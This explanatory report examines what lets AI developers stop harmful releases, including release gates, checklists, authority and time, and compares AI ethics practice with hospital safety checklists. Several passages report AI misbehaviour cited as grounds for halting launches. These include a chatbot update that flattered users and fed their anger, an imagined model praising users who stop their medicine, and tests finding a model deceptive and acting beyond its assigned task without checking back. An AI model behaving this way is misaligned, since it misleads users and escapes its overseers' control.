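# What developers need in order to refuse a harmful release: time, release schedules and institutional support

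## How a release gets stopped, and what that depends on

AI companies regularly release new models, updates and products built on their models, and they usually look for harm first. They fill in checklists, hold reviews, write impact assessments, document their models and follow written safety frameworks. These are *process tools*, procedures and documents meant to make a team look for harm before release.

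A process tool can reveal a problem, but stopping a release requires someone to object and someone more senior to listen, and both may have reasons not to. *Material conditions* are the time, staff, authority and job protection that people need to act on what a process tool shows. Without them, *refusal* (declining to build, approve or release something, alone or with others) is a lot to ask of an employee.

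Companies may supply tools for responsible AI work more readily than the conditions needed to use them well. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, most of them based on interviews. The use of tools such as checklists and documentation had grown steadily over the years, but more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. How much the tools can achieve under those circumstances depends on what happens between the day a model is ready and the day it is released to the public.

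### From finished candidate to public release

An imaginary company has a chatbot with a few million users. On a Monday, its training team finishes a *candidate*, an updated model that may replace the current one. The team wanted a warmer, more encouraging assistant. The company has already announced the update for Thursday of the following week, so the testers have eight working days. This is their *testing window*, the time they get with a finished or nearly finished product before its release.

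Engineers first run the candidate through automated evaluations, which score its answers to large sets of prompts. Specialists then spend hours talking to it. A safety team checks whether it will help someone plan an attack and how it answers a user in crisis. Finally, the company gives the candidate to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version (an "A/B test"). This sequence is loosely based on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

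On the first Wednesday, a tester notices that in long conversations the candidate congratulates users who mention that they have stopped taking their prescribed medicine. She writes this up and sends it to the safety lead, who compiles all the results into one report with a summary on top. The safety lead has more influence than the job title suggests, because whatever the summary omits will probably never reach the vice-president who decides on the release. The vice-president meets the safety lead and the product manager the day before launch. This meeting is the *release gate*, the point at which someone decides whether a product may go out.

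Real companies divide the work in similar ways. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, specialists document their findings on a model's most dangerous capabilities and colleagues comment. A designated Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. Testing can also start before the release candidate is finished. In the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic says it evaluated several snapshots during training, then based its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

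Some companies have also added a check before internal use, because a capable model with access to a company's own systems could do damage there before any customer sees it. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model before letting staff use it widely. OpenAI set up an evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which tested the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intended).

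### Kinds of process tool, and what their findings can do

The imaginary company could draw on five kinds of process tool:

- A checklist is a set of items that a team has to answer or tick off. With a fairness checklist, for instance, a product team records which groups of users might get worse results than others.
- In a review, people examine the product and judge whether it is fit to go out. Red teaming is one form, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out how it fails.
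- An impact assessment is a written forecast of whom a product could hurt, how badly and how probably. A good one for the warmer chatbot would have included a line about people with chronic illnesses.
- Model documentation is a record of how a model behaves and how its developer tested it. The system cards that Anthropic publishes with each model release are an example.
- In a written safety framework, a company sets out in advance which risks it will measure, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will apply. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a fill-in template with headings for each of these parts.

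Software toolkits supply numbers to all five. They can calculate, for example, whether a model makes more errors for one group than for another. Deng and colleagues count toolkits as a separate category, alongside policies and processes.

Whether a finding stops a release often depends less on the kind of tool that produced it than on the finding's status. A *blocking finding* is a test result or objection that, under the company's own rules, stops a release until someone resolves it. An *advisory finding* is one that the decision-maker must hear but may set aside. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that an update to its GPT-4o model felt slightly off. Their impression was advisory, the measured results looked good, and the company launched the update. Three days after completing the rollout, it began withdrawing the update because the model was flattering users and feeding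 their anger and doubts. OpenAI then promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

A developer can stop a release even when no finding requires it to. Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company kept the model from general release and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work, although, as Anthropic points out, its safety framework did not require this.

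Companies write their own blocking rules and can rewrite them. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It issued a substantially changed version in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Someone more senior may also decide to proceed despite an objection, which is called an *override*. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

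### Three steps to a stop

For a company to stop a harmful release, three things have to happen in order. Someone must find the harm in time (F). Someone must raise it with people who can act on it (R). And whoever decides at the release gate must uphold the objection (U). So:

chance of a stop = F × R × U

F is the chance that someone finds the harm before release. R is the chance that someone raises it given that someone has found it, and U is the chance that the decision-maker upholds the objection given that someone has raised it. Because R and U are conditional, the formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds even though the three steps are surely not independent.

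All three steps succeeded at OpenAI in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that internal testing of GPT-6.1 Astra found what the company regarded as high levels of deception, along with a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers raised concerns and the company scrapped a release planned for October. The case shows that a release can be stopped, even for a flagship product with a planned date. It doesn't show how often the steps fail, because newspapers usually have nothing to report when a tester misses a harm, or notices it and keeps quiet.

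The numbers in the following table are therefore invented. Each row follows 100 harmful candidates through the three steps, rounded to whole candidates.

| Invented scenario | F | R | U | Nobody finds the harm | Found, but nobody raises it | Raised, but set aside | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50 | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| Better checklist | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | 54 | 25 | 11 |
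| Better conditions for objecting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 58 |

At the starting values, the company stops 6% of harmful releases. Improving the checklist enough to raise F from 0.5 to 0.9 increases this to about 11%. Even a perfect checklist would only increase it to 12%, because R × U is 0.12 and F cannot exceed 1. With the original checklist, raising R and U to 0.8 gives 32%, and also raising F to 0.9 gives about 58%.

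The middle columns count the harmful products that the company releases even though somebody inside knows they are harmful. The number rises from 44 at the starting point to 79 with the better checklist. Most of the additional harm that the better checklist identifies is in products the company releases anyway. Knowing about a problem still helps, because staff can watch for it after launch and repair it sooner, but most people who call for better checklists want them to prevent harmful releases.

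The example is built to make a point. It starts R and U low, and it raises two factors in one scenario but only one in the other. Suppose instead that objecting is safe and bosses listen, so R and U are both 0.9, but testers find only a fifth of the harms. The company then stops 16% of harmful releases, and raising F to 0.9 increases that to 73%. In that case, a better checklist is the right investment. The arithmetic shows that a given absolute improvement does most good at the weakest step, and that strength at one step cannot make up for near-failure at another. It doesn't show which step is weakest at real companies, which has to be established from evidence.

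### What the formula leaves out

The steps influence each other over time. If the vice-president sets aside every objection, testers learn that writing one up is pointless and may stop looking very hard, so a low U lowers R and eventually F. A higher U can have the opposite effect. Raising U from 0.3 to 0.6 at the starting point doubles the chance of a stop to 12% if the other factors stay the same. If staff notice the change and R rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as a result, the chance is 18%. A calculation that changes one factor at a time will therefore tend to understate the effect of raising or lowering U.

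R also depends on how many people have seen the harm. Suppose three testers have each seen it, and each would speak up with a probability of 0.4. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks up would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But they work for the same manager and have watched the same colleagues get into trouble, so they are likely to stay silent for the same reasons, and the chance is probably lower. Adding testers helps with R mostly to the extent that they do not all fear the same thing.

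The table contains only harmful candidates, but a real company also tests many harmless ones, and testers will object to some of those by mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 candidates in 100 are harmful, and that testers flag half of these and a tenth of the harmless ones. They flag 5 harmful candidates and 9 harmless ones. If R and U are both 0.8 for every flag, the company stops about 3 harmful releases and 6 harmless ones. If R is 0.4 and U is 0.3, it stops fewer than one harmful release and about one harmless one. Making it easier to object and easier to win therefore stops more releases of both kinds. Ideally, U would be high for sound objections and low for mistaken ones, which requires someone with the time and skill to tell them apart.

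Even when stopping a release is the right decision, it keeps a useful product from its users or delays the repair of an older fault, and it may put the company behind its competitors. OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after its rival Anthropic insisted that Anthropic's own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the pause could put the two companies on different release timelines while both were preparing for expected stock market listings.

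A decision-maker should stop a release whenever p × H is greater than D, where p is the probability that the objection is sound, H is the loss from a harmful release and D is the loss from stopping. If H is ten times D, any objection with more than a 10% chance of being right is enough to justify stopping. H depends heavily on whether the company can withdraw the product. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update in about a day. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model for further safety testing. It could not have withdrawn that model after release, because anyone can download and keep an open-weight model's files. "This one can't be deprecated," its head of research wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

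Companies sometimes act before they are sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as one reason for the August slowdown preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When such an alarm is mistaken, a company loses less if it finds out quickly. There seem to be no public figures on losses from mistaken stops, so D is hard to estimate for any real case.

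### The material conditions behind each step

Finding harm before release requires enough time to test, people who know what to look for, and access to the version that will ship. Even well-resourced developers struggle with this. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admits that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

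To raise a concern about harm, developers need a way to reach the decision-maker that does not go only through people whose bonuses depend on the launch. They also need protection against *retaliation*, which is punishment for objecting or reporting, such as dismissal, a blocked promotion or a lawsuit. If the ordinary route fails, they can turn to *whistleblowing*, which is reporting wrongdoing or danger through a channel outside their line of management, inside or outside the company.

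An objection can succeed only if someone who approves the release has *stopping authority*, meaning the recognised right to halt a release or a piece of work, and if the release date can move. A vice-president who is allowed to refuse a release has less authority than the organisation chart suggests if refusing would mean cancelling a public announcement and explaining a missed quarterly target.

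Time matters at all three steps, because it lets testers find more problems and also lets people check what the testers find. The tester who noticed the remarks about medicine on the first Wednesday had four full working days before the gate meeting, enough to run a few hundred more conversations and count how often such remarks appeared. If she had noticed them the day before the launch, she would have had one alarming transcript, and the vice-president would have had no time to find out whether it was a fluke.

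## What checklists and reviews achieve inside AI companies

Many companies have begun checking AI products for harm routinely only in the past few years. Deng and colleagues found that in studies published up to 2022, many developers said they had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had done so usually acted on their own initiative or after a public complaint. More recent interviewees often describe fairness tests as routine, and companies have created posts such as AI ethics specialist. Some companies count good documentation of model evaluations towards *key performance indicators*, the targets managers use to judge an employee's work.

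For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. Few teams used such checklists in their daily work at the time. By 2024, a second study led by Madaio found data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to fit their products and adding them to existing workflows.

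Participants in the 2020 study thought a checklist could turn scattered efforts into a process and give more influence to the one person on the team who kept bringing up fairness. But their teams had to ship quickly, and the risk of becoming the colleague who slowed everyone down discouraged people from raising problems. A checklist probably reduces that risk a little, since pointing to an item on a list is easier than announcing a private worry, but it won't help much if everyone knows that the item has never delayed anything.

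### From a short deadline to a ticked box

Deng and colleagues describe how low priority, reported in more than 120 of the studies they reviewed, can reduce a process tool to a formality. Staff who test for bias or privacy problems often have to work within a timeline and budget that the model developers or the product team have already set. That leaves too little time for a serious evaluation, so they run the quick tests and skip the deeper analysis. Eventually people fill in the form mainly because it is due. Practitioners in several studies feared that their own reviews were becoming "check-the-box" exercises.

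Short staffing makes this worse. Companies tend to assign engineers to the core model first, which leaves few people with the skills for fairness testing. When those people ask for money or a later launch, leaders often resist, and some of their colleagues choose better-resourced work instead. Startups, which may be struggling to survive, have even less capacity for fairness work than large companies with dedicated teams.

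The links in this path come from different studies, so it is a plausible mechanism rather than something researchers observed in one team from start to finish. Teams can also lack expertise or training as well as time. More than 120 papers in the review report this problem, even among people whose job is responsible AI. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. Such a team might well have completed a checklist just as superficially with an extra month.

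### How much the studies can show

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. In three, researchers observed and questioned people as they worked, and only two were controlled experiments. People who do responsible AI work know better than anyone whether they had time to do it properly, but they also have a reason to say that their team needs more time, and interviewing more of them wouldn't remove that bias. The figure of "more than 120 papers" is the number of papers in which the problem comes up, so it can't be converted into a share of companies or releases.

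The review also includes little about the companies that build the most capable models. Its literature search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they suspect the pace and the stakes create different problems. Conditions there could be better than those in the studies, because these companies can afford specialist safety staff, or worse, because they are racing each other.

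Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition weakens ethical oversight even where the formal structures remain in place. The evidence is weak because Frimpong worked alone, used only public documents, and chose the companies partly because they had already had public controversies over governance.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the effect of an ethics document separately from the effect of the workplace around it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society whose code of ethics tells members, among other things, to avoid harm. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers each made 11 decisions about short fictional scenarios. The researchers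 told some participants to consider the code and compared them with a control group. They observed no effect on the decisions.

Nobody in this experiment had a launch date to meet or a manager to please, so a lack of time or authority cannot explain the result. It suggests that some documents have little effect even under easy conditions, perhaps because readers already agree with them. But a code of ethics is much vaguer than a checklist, which may include items such as comparing error rates between men and women. The fictional scenarios also presented participants with an ethical problem, whereas a good checklist is supposed to help people notice one. The result therefore gives much more reason to doubt general statements of principle than specific tests.

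### Who controls the time

The interview studies are most useful when they show who could have given the testers more time and why that person didn't. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and fourteen worked on it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release.

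A few of these organisations had begun to build stronger safeguards. Interviewees mentioned internal review boards, a route for taking problems to management, and procedures that held teams to their commitments. Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could improve. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to be able to veto a system without being overridden. The participants were self-selected, and the workshop could not test whether such vetoes would work.

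By 2023, more companies employed people specifically to work on ethics. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews, mostly with such staff, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff, who still had to persuade product managers, the people who coordinate work on a product and answer for its schedule, to find time for their recommendations. One interviewee summed up the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

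The timing of reviews also mattered. Teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious objection meant rushed changes. Interviewees had better experiences when teams came to them during the design stage, because a suggestion could then change the product's direction without wasting months of work. A company that wants more from its reviews could therefore start by holding them earlier, which may cost less than postponing launches. Early review works less well for harms that appear only in the finished model.

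Some of the resistance consisted of demands for precision. When one ethics worker recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed answer, and without an agreed threshold a score is at best advisory. An intern at a company that measured success by user engagement described an even harder test. To slow the product down, his team had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by not doing so. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. A company with that standard of proof will set aside many objections that are probably right.

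Product managers describe their power as quite limited. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them and surveyed 303 people in product management. The interviewees saw themselves mostly as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. Some assumed that another team had already checked for harm. One pointed out that promotions depended on shipping products, which gives product managers little incentive to hold one back.

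Ethics staff hold product managers responsible, as did the software engineers whom Widder and colleagues studied in 2023, while product managers hold the people above them responsible. These views are compatible, because a product manager can probably find two days for a test but usually can't move a launch that the chief executive has announced. Still, if each level believes that another is responsible, a company may release a harmful product without anyone having decided to accept the harm.

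The survey also shows which practices people adopt when resources are short. About 47% of respondents said they considered and protected data privacy, which one person can do alone. Only 25% audited generative AI tools, and 14% did adversarial testing or red teaming. A fifth did none of the listed practices. Clear incentives were associated with more auditing and adversarial testing, but had no statistically significant association with privacy precautions or transparency measures. This fits the idea that checks requiring a lot of time and resources need support from management, while less demanding ones can continue without it.

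In the study, respondents whose companies had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing. The abstract describes this as "fourteen times more likely", but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 14 doesn't multiply the likelihood by 14. If 5% of respondents without a policy reported adversarial testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42% of those with a policy did, which is between eight and nine times the share.

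Even the corrected figure doesn't show that a policy causes testing. A company may write a policy and hire testers because it already takes the risks seriously. Respondents reported both the conditions at their company and their own behaviour, and nobody checked either. Only about half called themselves product managers, many worked in industries such as manufacturing or retail, and using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify for the survey. Google funded the research. Above all, the survey asked whether people carried out a check, which can happen without changing the product.

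### Asking only for what fits before launch

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) examines what happens after a check. For the paper, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company is willing to release. The interviewees had learned to ask for a basic version of ethics. They concentrated on the clearest risks, especially those that could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, and bargained over which fixes had to come before the launch and which could wait for a later version. One interviewee mainly proposed fixes that a team could still make at the very end of development, because most product teams didn't think about ethics until then.

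Quick repairs are a sensible way to get something done with little power, and they had some success. An ethics team working on a generative AI product wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Other quick repairs went badly. One company introduced a list of blocked terms across all its systems before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke some of those systems.

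Several interviewees couldn't count on the basic conditions for testing. One product team didn't give an ethics team access to the system as customers would experience it, so the testers had to write their own programs to collect its outputs. Another interviewee said product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret, which makes it hard to plan repairs that take more than a few weeks.

One company with well-defined ethics guidelines and formal release procedures called in an applied scientist three months before a major launch and told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Three months is far longer than the eight working days at the imaginary company with the chatbot, but a long testing window is of limited use if no finding can affect the launch.

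People working on generative AI at different companies also told Ahlawat and colleagues that some of the faults that made the news after a release had already been known inside the company. A better checklist would not have prevented those releases, because somebody had already found the problem. The releases were not necessarily all mistakes. Some interviewees thought it reasonable to release a product labelled as experimental and learn from how people used it. Others believed product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. An outsider who hears only that a company set aside a warning can't tell whether it was reckless or made a defensible trade-off.

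### Can better tools make up for missing time and staff?

Many researchers hope that better tools can at least partly make up for developers' lack of time. Deng and colleagues found a substantial body of work calling for tools that take less time and expertise to use. Such a tool would include explanations of its metrics, help engineers choose a suitable test and run inside the software they already use. Engineers can run a ten-minute test without having to argue for a change to the schedule.

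This has worked at some companies. Some of the ethics teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study built measures of fairness or toxicity into the platform that product teams used for A/B tests. Engineers then saw these measures next to the business figures without having to ask for them, and a small ethics team could cover many products that it had no time to examine individually. This saves time for the teams with the fewest staff.

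The opposing view is that tools mostly reveal problems their users have no power to fix. An engineer whose team had added a fairness metric to such a platform said, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." The interviewees generally had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. This is to be expected, since measuring a problem takes a product team almost no effort, while fixing it may mean dropping a feature or delaying a launch.

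Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that few gave guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation. Many recommend involving a wide range of people, but most of their practical support is for technical tasks that one technical employee can do alone. Wong and colleagues collected the toolkits in 2021 and did not observe anyone using them. It is also unclear how much difference better guidance would make, since it would not give employees the power to delay a launch.

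How much a faster tool can make up for a lack of time depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose that a full bias evaluation at the imaginary company takes six of the eight working days before launch, leaving two for repairs. A tool that cuts the evaluation to half a day leaves seven and a half, which is enough to build a filter on the model's outputs that takes five days. But if the repair requires new training data that takes six weeks to collect, it doesn't fit in either case. The team learns about the fault sooner with the faster test, but someone still has to postpone the launch or accept the fault.

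There is therefore good reason to expect better tools to help with tests and quick repairs, but the sceptics have the stronger case on slow or expensive repairs. None of the individual studies describes a tool that by itself made an unwilling product team give up a feature or a launch date. Faster tests also carry a risk when the launch date is fixed, because they make it easier to choose a patch over a repair of the underlying fault. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees already expected product teams to choose the patch nine times out of ten when specialists weren't involved.

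### When companies have to act on the result

Product teams were most willing to change course when the law was involved. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that a lawyer who calls something a legal requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Some companies had created entire teams to document models or reduce unfairness in ad delivery because legislation required it. Even rules that are not yet in force can help, since practitioners cite them to argue for staff and money.

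Companies can also strengthen their reviews without waiting for a law. At one company, the ethics review began as a voluntary service, and its staff had to chase product teams to take part. It later became compulsory with support from leadership. At companies with established release procedures, specific people had to approve each stage. Interviewees recalled senior leaders who read the documentation closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data. Product teams had to make essential changes before release, while slower repairs received lower priority. This is the best evidence in these studies that a review can change a product. But the scientist whose findings didn't matter also worked at a company with formal procedures, so a compulsory review can still have no effect on the launch.

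Performance targets work in a similar way. Some ethics teams agreed on joint targets with product teams, so that both would lose by ignoring a problem. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had heard early on that everything would change if the chief executive ever adopted a fairness goal as one of the company's main metrics. A target's effect depends heavily on what it measures. Making documentation part of performance reviews has usefully kept people at a laborious task, but they could meet that target even if the company never acted on the documents.

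Legal pressure also has limits. In a small group of studies that Deng and colleagues discuss, companies in regulated fields such as finance, recruitment and healthcare often formally required fairness testing, but rarely provided systematic support or assigned people who knew how to do it. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had seen their teams shift towards legal requirements at the expense of making models easier to understand. One product manager said that when a fairness improvement would hurt the product and there was no apparent legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

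A law or a target thus seems to help most when it comes with people who can do the test and a rule about what happens if the product fails. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because none of the individual studies gave the same checklist to comparable teams that differed in whether they had the time and authority to act on it. Studies of surgical checklists come closer to that comparison, because hospitals have introduced them under very different conditions.

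## Hospital checklists: one tool under different conditions

Hospitals have a kind of evidence that AI companies lack. Many have introduced similar checklists under very different conditions and counted how many patients died or caught infections before and after. Some of these programmes seemed to save many lives, while others made no measurable difference.

### What a surgical team checks

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. Before anaesthesia, a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, the planned procedure and any known allergies. Just before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and expected blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within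 the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete.

Most of these steps are quick, and surgical teams already know they should do them. The checklist reduces the chance that someone will forget one. Its designers also included introductions and briefings to improve communication in the operating room.

### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

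Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards, each until they left hospital or 30 days had passed. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

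These hospitals had a good deal of help. Each had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and its administration had to support the project. The researchers told the local leaders where their hospital's practice was weak, supplied training material and visited every site. Three hospitals started giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were frequent.

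It is hard to tell which part of all this helped. Haynes and colleagues measured six of the safety steps directly, and the figures for three of the hospitals show how little the steps and the outcomes sometimes had to do with each other:

| Hospital | Patients who received all six measured steps | Patients who received antibiotics correctly | Patients with a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1% before, 94.2% after | 98.1% before, 96.9% after | 11.6% before, 7.0% after |
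| Site 5 | 0% before, 0% after | 29.8% before, 96.2% after | 21.4% before, 5.5% after |
| Site 6 | 1.4% before, 18.1% after | 25.4% before, 50.6% after | 10.1% before, 9.7% after |

At site 5, surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, and better use of antibiotics could explain much of that. At site 1, staff were already taking nearly all the measured steps, yet complications still fell by about 40%. The new team briefings may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held them as standard before. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the *Hawthorne effect*). The overall improvement remained after Haynes and colleagues accounted for whether an observer was in the room, but teams without an observer could still have known that their results were part of the study.

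Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010, the province required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and that of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

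Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The province did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the checklist.

### Michigan: a checklist with authority behind it

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that clinicians insert into a large vein, and it can let bacteria into the bloodstream. In 2004, intensive care units across Michigan began the Keystone project to prevent the resulting infections. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), Pronovost, Needham and colleagues analysed results from 103 units. The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Using a statistical model that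 accounted for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction.

The programme promoted five practices. Clinicians were to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter at the groin if possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needed. A checklist helped staff follow these practices. If a clinician skipped one during an insertion, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency.

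This rule came from an earlier project at the Johns Hopkins Hospital, where Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues (2004), in *Eliminating Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit*, gave nurses the power to stop a catheter insertion. Some factory workers have similar authority to stop work. When a nurse reminds a doctor to put on a gown, the reminder is a blocking finding if the nurse can stop the insertion and an advisory finding if not.

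Senior managers made some of the practices possible. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their intensive care units' catheter kits. The organisers wrote to every chief executive with the evidence and asked them to stock it. Six weeks later, 56 hospitals had it in stock and 43 kept it on their catheter supply carts. Nurses could not have made anyone use chlorhexidine if it wasn't within reach, however much authority they had.

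The hospitals also provided staff time. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work, and they joined conference calls every other week and statewide meetings twice a year. In their original plan, the organisers predicted that improvement would correlate with leadership involvement, dedicated staff time and a doctor who championed the programme. These are largely the conditions that AI ethics staff say they lack. But Pronovost and colleagues could not work out how much each component contributed, and they did not observe how closely staff followed the five practices.

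Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, called it a myth that a "simple checklist" had produced the results. They attributed the success to a wider social effort, in which units felt pressure to keep up with their peers, exchanged advice and saw their own infection figures. They warned that hospitals that copied only the checklist risked reproducing the programme's appearance without whatever made it work. This account is plausible, but it is best read as an informed hypothesis, because two of the paper's five authors had helped run the programme and nobody had studied the units from the inside while it was under way.

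Michigan's results had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme. But the units with continuous data showed a similar pattern, and later research with comparison groups strengthened the case for a real effect. In one analysis, deaths in hospital fell more at 95 participating hospitals than at 364 others in the surrounding region, although the decline in deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In 2012, Marsteller and colleagues tested the programme in a different group of hospitals, using random assignment. Infections were falling generally, but they fell faster in hospitals with the programme. This is good evidence that the whole package can work, though the trial did not compare a checklist backed by authority with the same checklist on its own.

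### England tries to match Michigan

Between 2009 and 2011, a government agency in England ran a programme called Matching Michigan in more than 200 intensive care units. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the rate Michigan had reached.

The units joined in four groups at different times, and infections fell just as fast in units still waiting to join as in those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate, also fell at the same rate. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a clear success, but English hospitals were evidently getting better at preventing these infections anyway, so nobody could say how much the programme had added. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025), hospitals also varied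 considerably in how they detected and reported infections.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. In one participating unit, staff said the programme had transformed their work. In five, it had strengthened existing efforts. In the other eleven, staff attributed little of what they did to the programme. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they were supposed to use the checklist during an insertion, and only two units consistently used it that way. Other units treated it as a form for auditing the work afterwards.

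Support from senior doctors greatly affected what nurses could do. Where the lead consultant (a senior doctor) firmly supported the programme, nurses could tell the junior doctors, who inserted most of the catheters, to put on a gown and mask and expect them to obey. In the transformed unit, a senior nurse watched each insertion and was explicitly encouraged to interrupt. The consultants let nurses watch them too, so everyone could see that the rules applied to all ranks.

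Elsewhere, senior doctors could stop juniors from following the checklist. One junior doctor had inserted catheters wearing only gloves because one consultant worked that way and would not allow anything else. Trainees who resisted could expect the consultant to make "the rest of your day miserable". The junior doctor already knew the correct procedure, so another reminder would not have helped.

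Eleven units struggled to involve their hospital's executives, and their involvement could also do harm. A senior nurse said executives emailed to ask why the unit had not submitted its data, and staff then went "back to just tick boxing". In the units where the programme did best, executives or senior clinicians gave it authority and resources as well as asking for data.

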